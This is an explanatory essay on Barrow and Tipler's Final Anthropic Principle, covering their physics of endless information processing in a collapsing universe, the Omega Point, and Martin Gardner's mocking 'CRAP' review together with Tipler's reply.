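# The Final Anthropic Principle and Martin Gardner's Parody of It

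## What does the Final Anthropic Principle say, and how does it differ from the other anthropic principles?

The Final Anthropic Principle (FAP) is the conjecture that intelligent life had to appear at some point in the history of the universe and that, once it has appeared, it will never die out. The English cosmologist John Barrow and the American mathematical physicist Frank Tipler proposed it in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), a book on how the structure of the universe bears on the existence of observers. Martin Gardner, a science writer and well-known critic of pseudoscience who wrote the "Mathematical Games" column in *Scientific American* for twenty-five years, reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* in May 1986 and renamed the principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle, or CRAP.

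Barrow and Tipler define four anthropic principles, the last of which is the FAP. Hardly anyone disputes the first, so it matters a great deal whether accepting it gives any reason to accept the FAP.

### The weak principle

The physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" at a 1973 symposium in Kraków honouring Copernicus's 500th birthday. Astronomers since Copernicus had learned to distrust any theory that gives human beings a special place. Carter thought some of them had taken this distrust too far, and he described his aim as a middle way between anthropocentrism and an equally unjustified opposite (Carter, 1983). Observers can live only where and when conditions permit, so their surroundings need not be typical of the universe as a whole.

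According to the Weak Anthropic Principle (WAP), the conditions required for our existence restrict what we can observe. In Barrow and Tipler's version, the values we measure must be compatible with the existence of places where carbon-based life can evolve, and with a universe old enough for it to have already done so.

Barrow and Tipler's standard example is carbon. The early universe contained hydrogen and helium but no carbon. Stars make carbon in their interiors and scatter it when they die, which takes billions of years. Anyone made of carbon will therefore see a universe that is old and, because it has been expanding all that time, at least some ten billion light years across. Barrow and Tipler conclude that the size of the universe should surprise nobody. Nor does it show that space must be full of civilisations, because a universe would need to be about this big to support even one.

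The WAP has helped explain a coincidence in physics. In 1937 Paul Dirac noticed that two enormous numbers roughly agree: the number of particles in the observable universe, and a number that expresses how weak gravity is. The first number grows with time, so Dirac inferred that gravity must be weakening for the two to keep agreeing. Robert Dicke later pointed out that they agree at about the age of the universe when ordinary stars are shining, which is also when there are astronomers to notice the agreement. Given this selection effect, the coincidence is no reason to think that gravity changes.

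### Two meanings of "must"

Carter's second principle, the strong one, concerned the constants of physics. It holds that the universe "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point. Carter (1974), in *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology*, called it "rather more questionable" than the weak principle. The "must" expresses an inference, because we conclude from our own existence that the universe permits observers. Similarly, someone who finds the lights on in a house may say that the owner must have paid the electricity bill, without meaning that the owner was bound to pay it.

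Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, stresses that Carter offered this as a way to make predictions. Carter said it could serve as an explanation only if one supposed an ensemble of universes with different constants, of which we could see only a habitable one. This limit on which universe we could see is again a selection effect, on a larger scale.

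Barrow and Tipler's Strong Anthropic Principle (SAP) sounds almost the same. It says that the universe "must have those properties which allow life to develop" in it at some point. Ellis considers the two versions essentially identical, but others disagree. *The Trouble with "Puddle Thinking"* (2021) objects that the book gives an old name to a new idea by making the "must" speculative, and *The Emperor's Last Clothes?* (2008) asks what the word is supposed to mean.

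Ellis is right on paper, but the difference shows in the three readings Barrow and Tipler give the sentence. One is that the universe was designed with the goal of producing observers. Another is that our universe could not exist without an ensemble of others, whereas Carter needed the ensemble only if he wanted an explanation. The other is the Participatory Anthropic Principle (PAP) of the physicist John Wheeler, who also wrote the book's foreword. It holds that "Observers are necessary to bring the Universe into being." Wheeler drew on quantum mechanics, where on some interpretations an observation settles which of several possible outcomes becomes real. None of the three readings follows from the fact that we are here, so the book's SAP is much stronger than Carter's. The historical study *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* attributes the common belief that anthropic reasoning was always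 about purpose largely to the debate that followed the book.

### From the strong principle to the final one

Under the FAP, as the book words it, intelligent information-processing "must come into existence in the Universe", and after that "it will never die out". Barrow and Tipler give their motive in only a few lines. They suppose that the SAP is true and that intelligent life had to arise. If it then died out at our stage of development, long before it had measurably affected the universe at large, it would be hard to see why it had to arise at all. They therefore generalise the SAP so that life arises and then persists.

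This argument is weak because an early step relies on an undefended assumption that life *had* to arise. The SAP requires only that the universe *allow* life.

Even if life was bound to arise, it doesn't follow that it will last forever, because something can be inevitable without having a purpose. Given the laws of physics and the state of the early universe, stars may have been bound to form, but nobody concludes that they will shine forever or finds it mysterious that they burn out. If life was inevitable in the same way, its causes explain it completely and its extinction would leave no puzzle. Early extinction looks odd only to someone who already thinks life exists to accomplish something. Even a purpose would not guarantee that life never dies out, since life could eventually finish its task, even if that took a trillion years.

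Could a selection effect do better? Barrow and Tipler present the WAP as an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, so it is fair to test the FAP the same way. Let $a$ be the hypothesis that life will last for ever, $b$ the hypothesis that it will die out at some time after today, and $E$ the evidence that we exist now. Then

$$\frac{P(a\mid E)}{P(b\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid a)}{P(E\mid b)}\times\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

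Both hypotheses can share exactly the same past. If they do, they make our present existence equally probable, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Our existence rules out universes in which life never began, but it can't help us tell a universe where life continues forever from one where it ends next century, because we would be here in both. (This would change if whatever makes life last also made it more likely to begin, but that would need a separate argument.) If we also assume that we are a random draw from all observers who will ever live, our existence does bear on the future, but it counts against the FAP, because we would be improbably early if the FAP were true.

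One argument in the book, Carter's, does use the WAP to predict something about the Earth's future. If the evolution of intelligence needed several very improbable steps, then on the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they will usually take up most of the time available. Our arrival after about 4.6 billion years then suggests that the Earth has little habitable time left, less than an eighth of that span if there were seven such steps and less than a ninth if there were eight. But this prediction depends on the physical premise that a planet stays habitable for a limited period, and our existence is evidence only of how much of that period has passed. The argument also sets a limit on the time remaining, so it doesn't support the FAP's claim of endless survival.

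Ćirković and Bostrom make the same distinction in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*. They treat Carter's strong principle as a rule of method and the FAP as a conjecture that observation might refute.

Barrow and Tipler call both the SAP and the FAP "quite speculative" and deny that either is an established principle of physics. They also tell readers not to infer their beliefs from the book, since scientists like to work out rival possibilities and use observation to decide between them. Given that description, "hypothesis" would have been a better word than "principle" for the FAP.

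They do, however, claim that although the FAP has no moral content, its truth is the physical precondition for moral values to arise and continue to exist, since a lifeless universe would contain none. If values need beings who hold them, they can indeed last for ever only if such beings do. But values can arise even if life exists only for a while, and they have arisen on Earth whether or not the FAP is true. Wanting values to last is also no evidence that they will.

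### What is supposed to survive

Barrow and Tipler chose the phrase "intelligent information-processing" because they do not expect human beings to live for ever. They accept that the universe will end in extreme cold or extreme heat, that *Homo sapiens* can survive neither, and that species normally go extinct anyway. But our civilisation and its values might continue through intelligent machines, which "may be our ultimate heirs".

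Barrow and Tipler need a definition of life that does not require carbon. They count a system as living if it can reproduce itself in some environment and contains information that natural selection preserves. A salt crystal growing in solution copies its own structure, but it fails the test because no competition between variants decides which structure persists. A virus meets both conditions. Barrow and Tipler admit that a car does too, because it contains a great deal of information, human mechanics copy it much as a cell copies a virus, and rival models compete for buyers' money.

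Barrow and Tipler adapt Alan Turing's test for intelligence, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. They add that the questions should cover the fundamental laws of nature, and that some of the answers should strike scientists as highly creative.

The last chapter of the book goes further and treats a human being as a program. In their account, the body is the hardware that runs the program, DNA and nerve cells store it, and a disk or a book could in principle store it too. Barrow and Tipler compare this program to the soul as Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood it, the form of the body's activity. They concede that most of the routines in the human program exist only because of the peculiar body it controls, and that programs on other hardware would probably lack them. The minds that last would therefore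 not be much like ours. Treating life as a matter of information lets Barrow and Tipler define "for ever" exactly, through three conditions on how much information life processes and stores.

In *The Final Anthropic Principle*, a chapter of a book on the Big Bang, the philosopher Rem B. Edwards objects that they simply declare computers alive and intelligent, and that their definition leaves out much of "the fullness of human reality and value." He thinks they assume without proof, among other things, that machines are, or will be, as conscious as people and as valuable in themselves.

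Barrow and Tipler reply in their book that if a machine acts in every relevant way as a person does, we have no good reason to refuse to call it a person. They add that the arguments against granting rights to intelligent computers closely parallel those used in the nineteenth century against full rights for black people and for women. They also argue that everything an intelligent being does, including thinking, is a form of information processing, so the physical limits on information also limit any possible life.

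This last point is sound, but it supports pessimistic conclusions better than optimistic ones. If nothing in the universe can process information for ever, then nothing can live for ever, whatever else life involves. But endless information processing would not guarantee that anyone was there to enjoy it. To conclude that someone would be, we need the further premise that the right kind of processing is enough for a mind with experiences, and the behavioural reply does not establish this. The reply is a sensible rule for how to treat a machine whose conduct matches ours, but it does not show what goes on inside one. So Edwards's objection weakens the claim that what we care about would survive, but not the FAP as a claim about physics.

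Edwards also objects to Barrow and Tipler's claim that the true significance of life would become apparent only near the final state of the universe, because it turns everyone now alive into a means to a remote end. They may have meant only that life has had no large-scale physical effect so far. Still, the passage rests on the same idea that motivated their FAP, that life has to lead to something on a cosmic scale to make sense.

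### The universes it would have to survive in

Whether information processing can continue forever depends on how the universe develops. In 1986 cosmologists considered three main cases. In all three, the universe starts out expanding and gravity slows the expansion. The outcome then depends on the density of matter. Barrow and Tipler put the critical density at about 2 × 10⁻²⁹ grams per cubic centimetre, or roughly a dozen hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.

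Above that density, the universe is closed. Space is finite and curves back on itself, as the surface of a globe does in two dimensions, and gravity eventually reverses the expansion. Below the critical density, the universe is open, with space curving the opposite way, and it expands forever. A universe at exactly the critical density is flat and also expands forever, but more and more slowly.

Open and flat universes grow cold and empty, while a closed one ends in a final singularity, a state in which density rises without limit and the known laws of physics no longer apply. Although a closed universe seems the least suited to eternal life, Barrow and Tipler came to favour it, provided that it collapsed in a very special way towards what they called the Omega Point.

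These fates assume that empty space has no energy of its own. Physicists call such energy a cosmological constant if the amount in each cubic metre stays fixed. Matter thins out as space expands but this energy does not, so in a universe that keeps expanding, a positive constant eventually outweighs everything else and accelerates the expansion. Distant regions then separate so fast that no signal can ever again pass between them. Barrow and Tipler recognized the problem this posed for their principle, writing that in an ever-expanding universe with a positive constant, information processing dies out and life cannot survive indefinitely. When their book appeared, observations seemed to fit a universe without a cosmological constant.

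## How could thought go on for ever in a universe that ends?

Barrow and Tipler built their answer on the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Time Without End* (1979), a paper about a universe that never ends. Dyson complained that the few papers on the remote future read as if their writers were begging not to be taken seriously. He treated the subject as ordinary physics and asked whether life in an open universe could last forever on a finite supply of energy.

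Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so life could move into whatever bodies suited the cold. He also assumed a scaling law, on which a copy of a creature adapted to half the temperature would live the same life at half the speed. The copy would need a quarter of the power, because it thinks half as fast and each thought uses half as much energy. But a very cold body cannot radiate its waste heat quickly enough, so Dyson proposed that life hibernate for longer and longer stretches while its radiators kept working. On these assumptions, a society as complex as present-day humanity could have an infinite number of thoughts using about 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, a few hours of the Sun's output.

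A closed universe gave Dyson "a feeling of claustrophobia", and he ruled it out because of the energy required. In his model the background temperature rises as $t^{-2/3}$, where $t$ is the time left before the end. Under the scaling law, a creature accumulates experience at a rate proportional to its temperature and uses energy at a rate proportional to its temperature squared. A creature that stays at the background temperature would therefore use infinite energy and get only a finite amount of experience.

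Dyson concluded that biological clocks could never speed up enough to fit an infinite life into a finite universe. But by his own formulas, a creature whose temperature rises as $1/t$, where $t$ is the time left before the universe ends, would have infinite experience and use infinite energy. A closed universe could therefore allow an infinite life if it supplied unlimited energy, and Barrow and Tipler thought that a collapsing universe could.

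### What "forever" means

On page 659 of their book Barrow and Tipler state what it would take for life to last forever. They picture a path through spacetime, such as the history of one civilisation, that runs on to the c-boundary. This is the mathematical edge of spacetime, made up of its singularities and its points at infinity. They then set three conditions:

1. Information processing continues along the path all the way to the c-boundary.
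2. The total amount processed from now on is infinite, counting only what happens where signals can still reach the path.
3. The amount of information stored in that region grows without limit as the c-boundary approaches.

The third condition is needed because a finite memory must eventually repeat itself. A memory of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible states, so a machine with no new input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle. Barrow and Tipler put the capacity of a human brain at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, so an immortal human brain would run out of new thoughts after a very long but finite time. They say that such a being exists, subjectively, for only a finite time even if it runs forever. Dyson had the same worry and suggested storing records in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which his descendants could measure ever more precisely as the universe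 expanded.

The conditions apply to life collectively. Every individual could die and the FAP would still be true, provided that somebody inherited the records.

### The energy budget

Each bit has a price. According to Barrow and Tipler, the second law of thermodynamics limits the number of bits $I$ that anyone can process with energy $E$ at absolute temperature $T$:

$$I \le \frac{E}{k_B T\ln 2}$$

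Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Suppose a civilisation converted the whole Earth into energy and ran its computers at 3 K, roughly the present temperature of the radiation that fills space. The Earth's mass would supply about 5.4 × 10⁴¹ joules, and each bit requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so there would be enough energy for about 10⁶⁴ bits. All the matter in the visible universe would supply enough for about 10⁹⁸. Both totals are finite, so endless thought needs either a falling temperature, which reduces the energy required per bit, or an unlimited supply of energy.

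Some computer scientists disputed the formula because an idealised computer can run its steps backwards and so, in principle, need not dissipate energy at each step. Barrow and Tipler replied that a real machine must still take in new information and move it between its parts, and that the limit applies to those transfers. If they were wrong, thought would require less energy than they supposed, which would strengthen the case for the FAP.

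A closed universe gets hotter as it contracts, so each bit of information takes more energy to process, and the energy supply has to grow faster than the energy needed per bit. Barrow and Tipler get this energy from shear, the difference between the rates at which space contracts or expands in different directions. Radiation arriving from a contracting direction gains energy and looks hot, while radiation from an expanding direction looks cold, and an engine can run on the temperature difference.

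The calculation is on pages 665 to 667. Let $R$ be the size of the universe. Near the end $R$ shrinks as $t^{1/3}$, where $t$ is again the time left. The energy of the shear in each unit of volume rises as $R^{-6}$, while the volume falls as $R^3$. The total shear energy therefore grows as $R^{-3}$, which is $t^{-1}$, and the power available grows as $t^{-2}$. The temperature rises as $1/R$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Dividing power by temperature gives the greatest possible rate of processing, and adding it up from some starting time $t_0$ gives

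$$I \propto \int_t^{t_0} \frac{s^{-2}}{s^{-1/3}}\,ds=\int_t^{t_0}s^{-5/3}\,ds=\tfrac32\left(t^{-2/3}-t_0^{-2/3}\right)$$

As the remaining time $t$ falls to zero, the total becomes infinite. Late in the collapse, it roughly quadruples each time $t$ shrinks to an eighth of its previous value.

This also meets Dyson's objection, because a creature whose temperature rises as $1/t$ needs power that rises as $t^{-2}$, and the shear can supply power that rises at the same rate.

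Waste heat slows the growth of the total. Once life fills a closed universe, there is no outside to radiate into, so life has to dump its heat into the background radiation. The temperature and the total then both grow as $t^{-1/2}$, so the total still becomes infinite in the end. But all of these totals are upper limits, so they show only that the energy supply doesn't rule out endless thought. They don't show whether any machine could come near the limit in such conditions.

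### An endless life in a finite time

A clock carried by an observer measures proper time, and a closed universe has only a finite amount of it left. Barrow and Tipler argue that the right measure for a mind is subjective time, which they count by the bits the mind processes. Today the two advance together, so nobody needs to distinguish them. If every mind in the universe kept speeding up relative to clocks, Barrow and Tipler think those minds would have "no hesitation" in rejecting proper time.

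This looks like the paradox of Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that nobody can cross a room, because they must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on forever. The usual reply is that these halves are only a way of describing one continuous walk. Barrow and Tipler accept this reply and use it to support their own argument. In the kind of collapse they have in mind, the universe changes shape infinitely many times before it ends, and each change is a distinct physical event. A mind that had one thought per change really would have infinitely many thoughts.

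They admit that this works only if the changes continue all the way to $t=0$, and that quantum effects on gravity might stop them earlier. Physicists expect the known theory of gravity to fail at around the Planck time, some 10⁻⁴³ seconds from a singularity. If the $t^{-2/3}$ law held from one second before the end until then, the total would grow by a factor of about 10²⁹ and then stop, so it would be finite.

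### Why everyone must stay in touch

Infinite energy would not keep a mind going if its parts could no longer communicate. In a closed universe that contracts equally in all directions, any two observers, however close together, eventually reach a time when a signal from one can no longer reach the other before the final singularity. An event horizon, a limit beyond which signals can never pass, has then formed between them. A single being would eventually be unable to send signals from one part of itself to another. The book gives this as Dyson's reason for rejecting closed universes, citing a personal communication of 1982, but his published reason was the energy argument.

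An observer also could not escape by thinking faster inside a shrinking private region. Barrow and Tipler calculate that the region's radius would fall in proportion to $t$. Even in a universe dominated by shear, the available energy would then also fall in proportion to $t$, but it needs to grow without limit.

They therefore needed a collapse without event horizons, and turned to the Mixmaster model, which describes a closed universe that is the same at every point but not in every direction. Typically two directions shrink quickly while the third lengthens, though the total volume keeps falling. Then the lengthening direction starts to shrink and one of the others starts to grow. When one direction is short enough, light can travel all the way around the universe in that direction. If this happened in every direction, infinitely many times, all observers could exchange signals without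 end.

Mathematicians define the points of the c-boundary so that two observers arrive at different points only if no signal from some part of one observer's history can ever reach the other. In a universe without event horizons, everything that happens can eventually affect everyone, so all observers arrive at the same point. Barrow and Tipler call this point an omega point. H. J. Seifert had already proved that only a closed universe can have one.

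### Steering the collapse

Left to itself, a universe would almost certainly not reach the omega point. Charles Misner, who studied the Mixmaster model in the 1960s, hoped that light could cross the universe in every direction soon after the big bang, which would have explained why distant parts of the sky look so alike. But *Cosmological models from a geometric point of view* (2020) explains that horizons become harder to remove nearer the singularity, so in almost every case the removals happen only during a limited part of the universe's history. In 1986 Barrow and Tipler reported only "indications" that the probability of removing all the horizons was zero.

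Thirty years later, Brehm (2016) proved in *Bianchi VIII and IX vacuum cosmologies* that almost every Mixmaster universe without matter forms horizons towards its big bang. A big crunch in this model is a big bang run backwards, so the result also applies to the end of the universe. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero. Apart from some specially symmetric cases, nobody knew whether any exceptions existed.

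Barrow and Tipler argue on page 673 that life would have to create the exception. Once intelligent beings had spread through the whole universe, they could apply relatively small forces at the right moments to remove the horizons in one direction after another, infinitely many times. Dyson had wondered whether beings in a closed universe could break it open. Barrow and Tipler thought the known laws of physics ruled this out, but that beings might be able to change how the universe collapsed.

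Brehm suspects that solutions without horizons, though infinitely improbable, may lie arbitrarily close to every possible starting state. If so, a tiny push could in principle be enough for this scheme to work. But the push would have to be infinitely precise, and the Mixmaster model is chaotic, so small errors grow. To plan the whole manoeuvre in advance, beings would have to predict a chaotic system perfectly. If they instead corrected it as they went along, they would need to keep signalling across the universe, which is what the manoeuvre is meant to make possible.

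Barrow and Tipler say that steering also needs matter that can push differently in different directions, and they don't know whether suitable matter exists. They reason that such matter must exist if the FAP is true and the universe is closed. This is a prediction of a kind, but it gives no reason independent of the FAP to think that the steering would work.

### What the principle predicts

Barrow and Tipler wanted the FAP to be testable. Nobody can observe the far future, but if endless life will require matter to have certain properties, and those properties don't change over time, then matter should have them now.

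Barrow and Tipler argue that the universe should probably be closed, though they call this "only a weak prediction". Their main physical reason is that only a closed universe would let everyone stay in communication. They also tentatively object that open universes expand so fast that too few electrons and positrons would pair up into the atoms Barrow and Tipler hoped to use as memory. By their figures, though, open and flat universes could also supply enough energy for infinite processing. Tipler soon made a stronger claim in *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), which concludes that infinite processing and storage are possible only if the universe is closed and its future c-boundary is a single point.

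Thought can go on for ever only if a positive cosmological constant does not dominate the far future, for the reason given earlier. A small positive constant would not prevent this if the universe were dense enough to recollapse before the constant became dominant, and a negative one would help by forcing a collapse.

Barrow and Tipler also predict that no massless scalar field, the simplest kind of field, exists, because it would stop the oscillations of the Mixmaster collapse. They rule out universes in which disorder decreases during the contraction, since knowledge could not then keep growing. Some physicists had suggested looking for signs of such a reversal today, such as decayed radioactive atoms re-forming spontaneously, and the FAP predicts that they will find none.

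The most detailed prediction concerns particles. Near the end no solid object survives, so Barrow and Tipler propose to store information in states of particles. Each state needs more energy than the random jostling of its surroundings, or heat would erase the record, and all of them together must not use up the shear. As the temperature rises without limit, there must always be suitable states at still higher energies. If $E$ is the energy that corresponds to the temperature, the book requires a particle state with mass-energy $m$ such that

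$$E<m<E^{3(1-\varepsilon)},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<\tfrac23$$

where the number of states in use grows as $t^{-\varepsilon}$. Barrow and Tipler conclude that there can be no "great desert", the long gap that many theorists expected between the energy at which the electromagnetic and weak forces merge, around 100 GeV, and the one at which the strong force joins them, around 10¹⁵ GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts.)

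This conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula compares an energy with a power of an energy, so the answer depends on the units. At a temperature of 1,000 GeV, the most generous version of the formula requires a state between 10³ and 10⁹ GeV, and the desert has none. In electronvolts, the same temperature is 10¹² and its cube is 10³⁶, so the far side of the desert, at 10²⁴, is well within the permitted range. Barrow and Tipler worked out how the limits grow but not the constants that fix where they lie. The argument does support the more general prediction that particle states must continue to ever higher energies.

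A limit on information storage might also have ruled out the whole scheme. Jacob Bekenstein had argued that a region of radius $D$ containing energy $E$ can hold no more information than about $2\pi ED/\hbar c$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ the speed of light. Barrow and Tipler feared that this would make endless storage impossible in a closed universe, because $D$ shrinks to zero. They assumed that the limit does not apply where there are no event horizons, and said that the point needed investigation. Their worry may have been unnecessary, because they took $E$ to be the energy used for each bit, whereas in Bekenstein's limit it is all the energy in the region. On their figures, the total energy grows as $t^{-1}$ while the radius shrinks as $t^{1/3}$, so the limit grows as $t^{-2/3}$, provided that the energy of the shear counts towards $E$.

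Barrow and Tipler studied collapses that are the same at every point, and they also acknowledge that they "can only hope" a lumpier universe would behave similarly.

### The Omega Point

The name "Omega Point" comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. His superiors forbade him to publish his philosophical works, which appeared after his death in 1955. Teilhard thought that humanity was forming a thinking layer around the Earth, which would one day merge into a single mind, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He supposed that a spiritual energy exempt from the second law of thermodynamics would save this mind from the running down of the universe.

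Barrow and Tipler consider that theory refuted because thought uses ordinary energy. They calculate that the energy in a piece of bread can support at most about 10²⁵ bytes of thought. They keep Teilhard's idea of a universe that develops towards a mind, and the need for a bounded world. Teilhard thought the round Earth provided the boundary by pressing people together, and he gave space travel no important part in the future. For Barrow and Tipler, the boundary is closed space, and life has to fill all of it. Hallberg, in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, describes the FAP as a revision of Teilhard's cosmology that corrects his factual errors but commits worse psychological and religious ones.

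In the 1986 book, an omega point in small letters is a geometric feature that a universe could have even after all its inhabitants had died. Barrow and Tipler capitalize the term only if life survives to reach that point. On the last page they also assume that every possible history of the universe is real, as some physicists believe quantum mechanics implies, and that life survives in all of them. At the instant life reaches the Omega Point, they write, it will have taken control of all matter and forces in every logically possible universe, and it will have stored an infinite amount of information, including everything it is logically possible to know.

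Their calculations don't show that life would come to know everything. The c-boundary is an edge of spacetime, not a moment within it, so at every moment life would have stored only a finite amount of information. Even an infinite store need not contain everything, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd numbers. In footnote 123, attached to the book's penultimate sentence, they remark that a modern theologian might wish to call the totality of life at the Omega Point omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

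## What did Gardner object to, and how did Tipler answer?

Gardner quoted the book's closing sentences, including the footnote, near the end of his review in *The New York Review of Books* of 8 May 1986. Much of the review is friendly. Gardner calls the book "long, fascinating, exasperating", praises its history of the design argument, and says nobody could read it without learning a great deal. But he thinks each of the four principles is more speculative than the one before, and that the FAP takes Barrow and Tipler outside science altogether.

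### The weak and strong principles

Gardner considers the weak anthropic principle a trivial tautology and makes fun of it. He jokes that people usually say they are here because their parents met, but the principle lets them infer that their parents met from the fact that they are here. Similarly, he can work out where his nose and ears are from the fact that he wears spectacles.

The philosopher John Earman also struggled to find anything stronger than a tautology in the WAP, but Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, explained how a tautology can be useful. If small fish can slip through a net, the catch is poor evidence that the sea contains only big ones. The same goes for the coincidence that led Dirac to think gravity was weakening. Let $C$ be the coincidence and $L$ the fact that life like ours exists now. Dirac's theory makes $C$ almost certain, while ordinary cosmology seems to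 make it very unlikely, so $C$ looks like strong evidence for Dirac. But once we take $L$ into account,

$$P(C\mid L,\ \text{Dirac})\approx P(C\mid L,\ \text{ordinary cosmology})\approx 1$$

and $C$ no longer favours either theory. (Our existence could still favour whichever theory made life more probable, a complication that Earman says anthropic arguments tend to neglect.) Gardner's jokes miss this use of the WAP, because nobody in them is in danger of misreading the evidence.

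Gardner's discussion of the SAP relies mostly on the physicist Heinz Pagels, who had attacked anthropic reasoning in an article called "A Cozy Cosmology". Stephen Hawking and Barry Collins had used such reasoning to explain why the universe looks the same in all directions: if it didn't, galaxies could not have formed and we wouldn't be here. Pagels thought this explained nothing. Inflation, a theory on which the very early universe expanded enormously in an instant, offered a mechanism for smoothing the universe out. Gardner was surprised to find that Barrow and Tipler also criticised Hawking and Collins.

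Pagels wondered how "such a sterile idea" as the anthropic principle could spread so widely. He wrote that it "is the closest that some atheists can get to God," and suspected it appealed to scientists to whom the universe seemed made for them but who were unwilling to say that someone had made it.

Pagels had a good point about cases where physics can supply a mechanism. But the FAP is a claim about the future, so it isn't an alternative to inflation as an explanation of anything we see now. A critic of the FAP has to show that life can't last forever, or that we have no reason to think it will.

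### Whether anyone else is out there

Before discussing the FAP, Gardner turns to a quarrel Tipler had been having for years. Tipler had published "Extraterrestrial beings do not exist" in *Physics Today* in April 1981. The magazine printed readers' replies under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In them, some physicists welcomed the challenge to what they called the astronomer Carl Sagan's "unquestioned assertion" that the universe contains countless civilisations.

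Some planets are much older than the Earth, so Tipler argues that any intelligent species on them should be far ahead of us and able to build von Neumann machines, which are robots that copy themselves. A few such robots could multiply and reach every part of the galaxy in a short time by cosmic standards. We see no sign of them, so Tipler concludes that nobody ever built them.

Gardner cites two replies to this argument. Sagan and William Newman answered that "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and that the only way to know was to search. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Tipler of misunderstanding what biologists mean when they call our evolution improbable. They mean that evolution elsewhere would be very unlikely to take the same path, but other paths might also lead to intelligence.

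Sagan and Newman's slogan is wrong if taken literally. Let $q$ be the probability that we would see no sign of other civilisations if they existed. If they don't exist, that probability is 1, so seeing no sign multiplies the odds that we are alone by $1/q$. If $q$ is 0.9, the odds barely change, but if $q$ is 0.01, they rise a hundredfold. Tipler thinks $q$ is tiny because a single expanding civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy. Sagan thinks it is much larger because advanced civilisations might have good reasons not to expand. Nobody has data on the motives of aliens, so we can't tell from the silence alone which of them is right.

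### The universes that made a God

Gardner reaches the FAP only in the last few paragraphs. He describes intelligent machines spreading until "the entire cosmos teems with computer life", then quotes the passage in which life takes control of every possible universe. Gardner says, "The universes got together and created the Almighty," which reverses the traditional religious account of God creating the world.

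Gardner points out that the idea is not new. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), the philosopher Samuel Alexander had described a finite God who grows more perfect as the universe evolves. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", a supercomputer outlives a universe that has run down, becomes a god and creates a new one. Edwards also makes the comparison with Alexander, but he says Barrow and Tipler differ in holding that God also created the universe, since the future creates the past.

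Then comes the joke. In his "not so humble opinion", Gardner writes, "the last principle is best called CRAP, the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle."

Gardner's review does not mention Barrow and Tipler's exact conditions for life to last forever, their calculation of how much energy it would need, or their proposed ways to test the FAP. Gardner shows that their conclusion resembles theology and science fiction, but its resemblance to "The Last Question" is not evidence that a collapsing universe would run out of energy or that its parts would lose contact with each other. The ridicule is somewhat justified for the book's last page, where Barrow and Tipler go far beyond their own calculations.

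### The argument Gardner gave them

Gardner gives one account of the reasoning behind the FAP, but it isn't Barrow and Tipler's own. He says the absence of extraterrestrials leads them to the principle. In his account, because life exists only on Earth, its extinction would leave the universe without observers, and the universe "by PAP would have demolished itself!"

The FAP is compatible with intelligent life elsewhere. Barrow and Tipler explicitly allow for this on page 660, though they count the information such life generates only if it can eventually communicate with the civilisation they are following. Other civilisations would, if anything, make the FAP easier to satisfy, since life could survive even if we did not.

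The argument doesn't depend on the PAP either. Barrow and Tipler give their motive on page 23, in a passage that Earman quotes. They start from the SAP and worry that life might die out before it has had any "measurable non-quantum influence" on the universe at large. The word "non-quantum" excludes the kind of influence that the PAP attributes to observers. The PAP wouldn't support the argument anyway, because a universe that needed observers in order to come into being might still go on without them afterwards.

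Barrow and Tipler also favoured the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Under this interpretation, observers aren't needed to make one outcome real, which is the role the PAP gives them. Earman accuses anthropic theorists of "double dealing" because they use many worlds when they want an ensemble of universes and ignore it when they want observers to be essential.

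Gardner may have been thinking of a passage on page 674, where Barrow and Tipler look for a reason the cosmos might need life. Black holes slowly evaporate, and if one evaporated completely, it might leave a naked singularity, which has no horizon around it. If spacetime could not continue past that point, the evaporation would destroy the universe. Intelligent beings could prevent this by throwing matter into black holes to keep them from exploding, at least in a closed universe that didn't last too long. Life would then exist "to prevent the Universe from destroying itself!"

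Barrow and Tipler immediately add that they "do not really want to defend this possibility". The beings in this scenario save the universe by moving matter around, not by observing it. In Gardner's defence, the same page does mention that controversial readings of quantum mechanics might give other reasons to think life is essential. But Gardner himself put together the argument he attributes to Barrow and Tipler.

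### Tipler's letter

Tipler's long reply appeared in *The New York Review of Books* on 4 December 1986. He begins by saying that Gardner seems to have relied on "obsolete and quite inaccurate popular articles". Gardner had mocked the many-worlds interpretation for copying the entire universe at every measurement. Tipler answers that only the observer splits, and that the "worlds" are different aspects of that observer.

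He then defends the WAP with Carter's inequality, the formal version of Carter's argument that the Earth has little habitable time left. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time $T$ and that intelligence needs $n$ steps, each of which would normally take far longer than $T$. The chance that all of them have happened by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. On the few planets where they all happen in time,

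$$P(\text{all done by }t)=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n,\qquad \text{average time left}=\frac{T}{n+1}$$

With one improbable step, intelligence arrives on average halfway through the habitable period, and with nine, it arrives on average when only a tenth of the period remains. This is neither obvious nor trivial, so Tipler has a good answer to anyone who thinks the WAP leads only to remarks about spectacles. The WAP contributes the restriction to planets where intelligence arose. The rest of the prediction depends on how many improbable steps there were, and biologists have no agreed way to count them.

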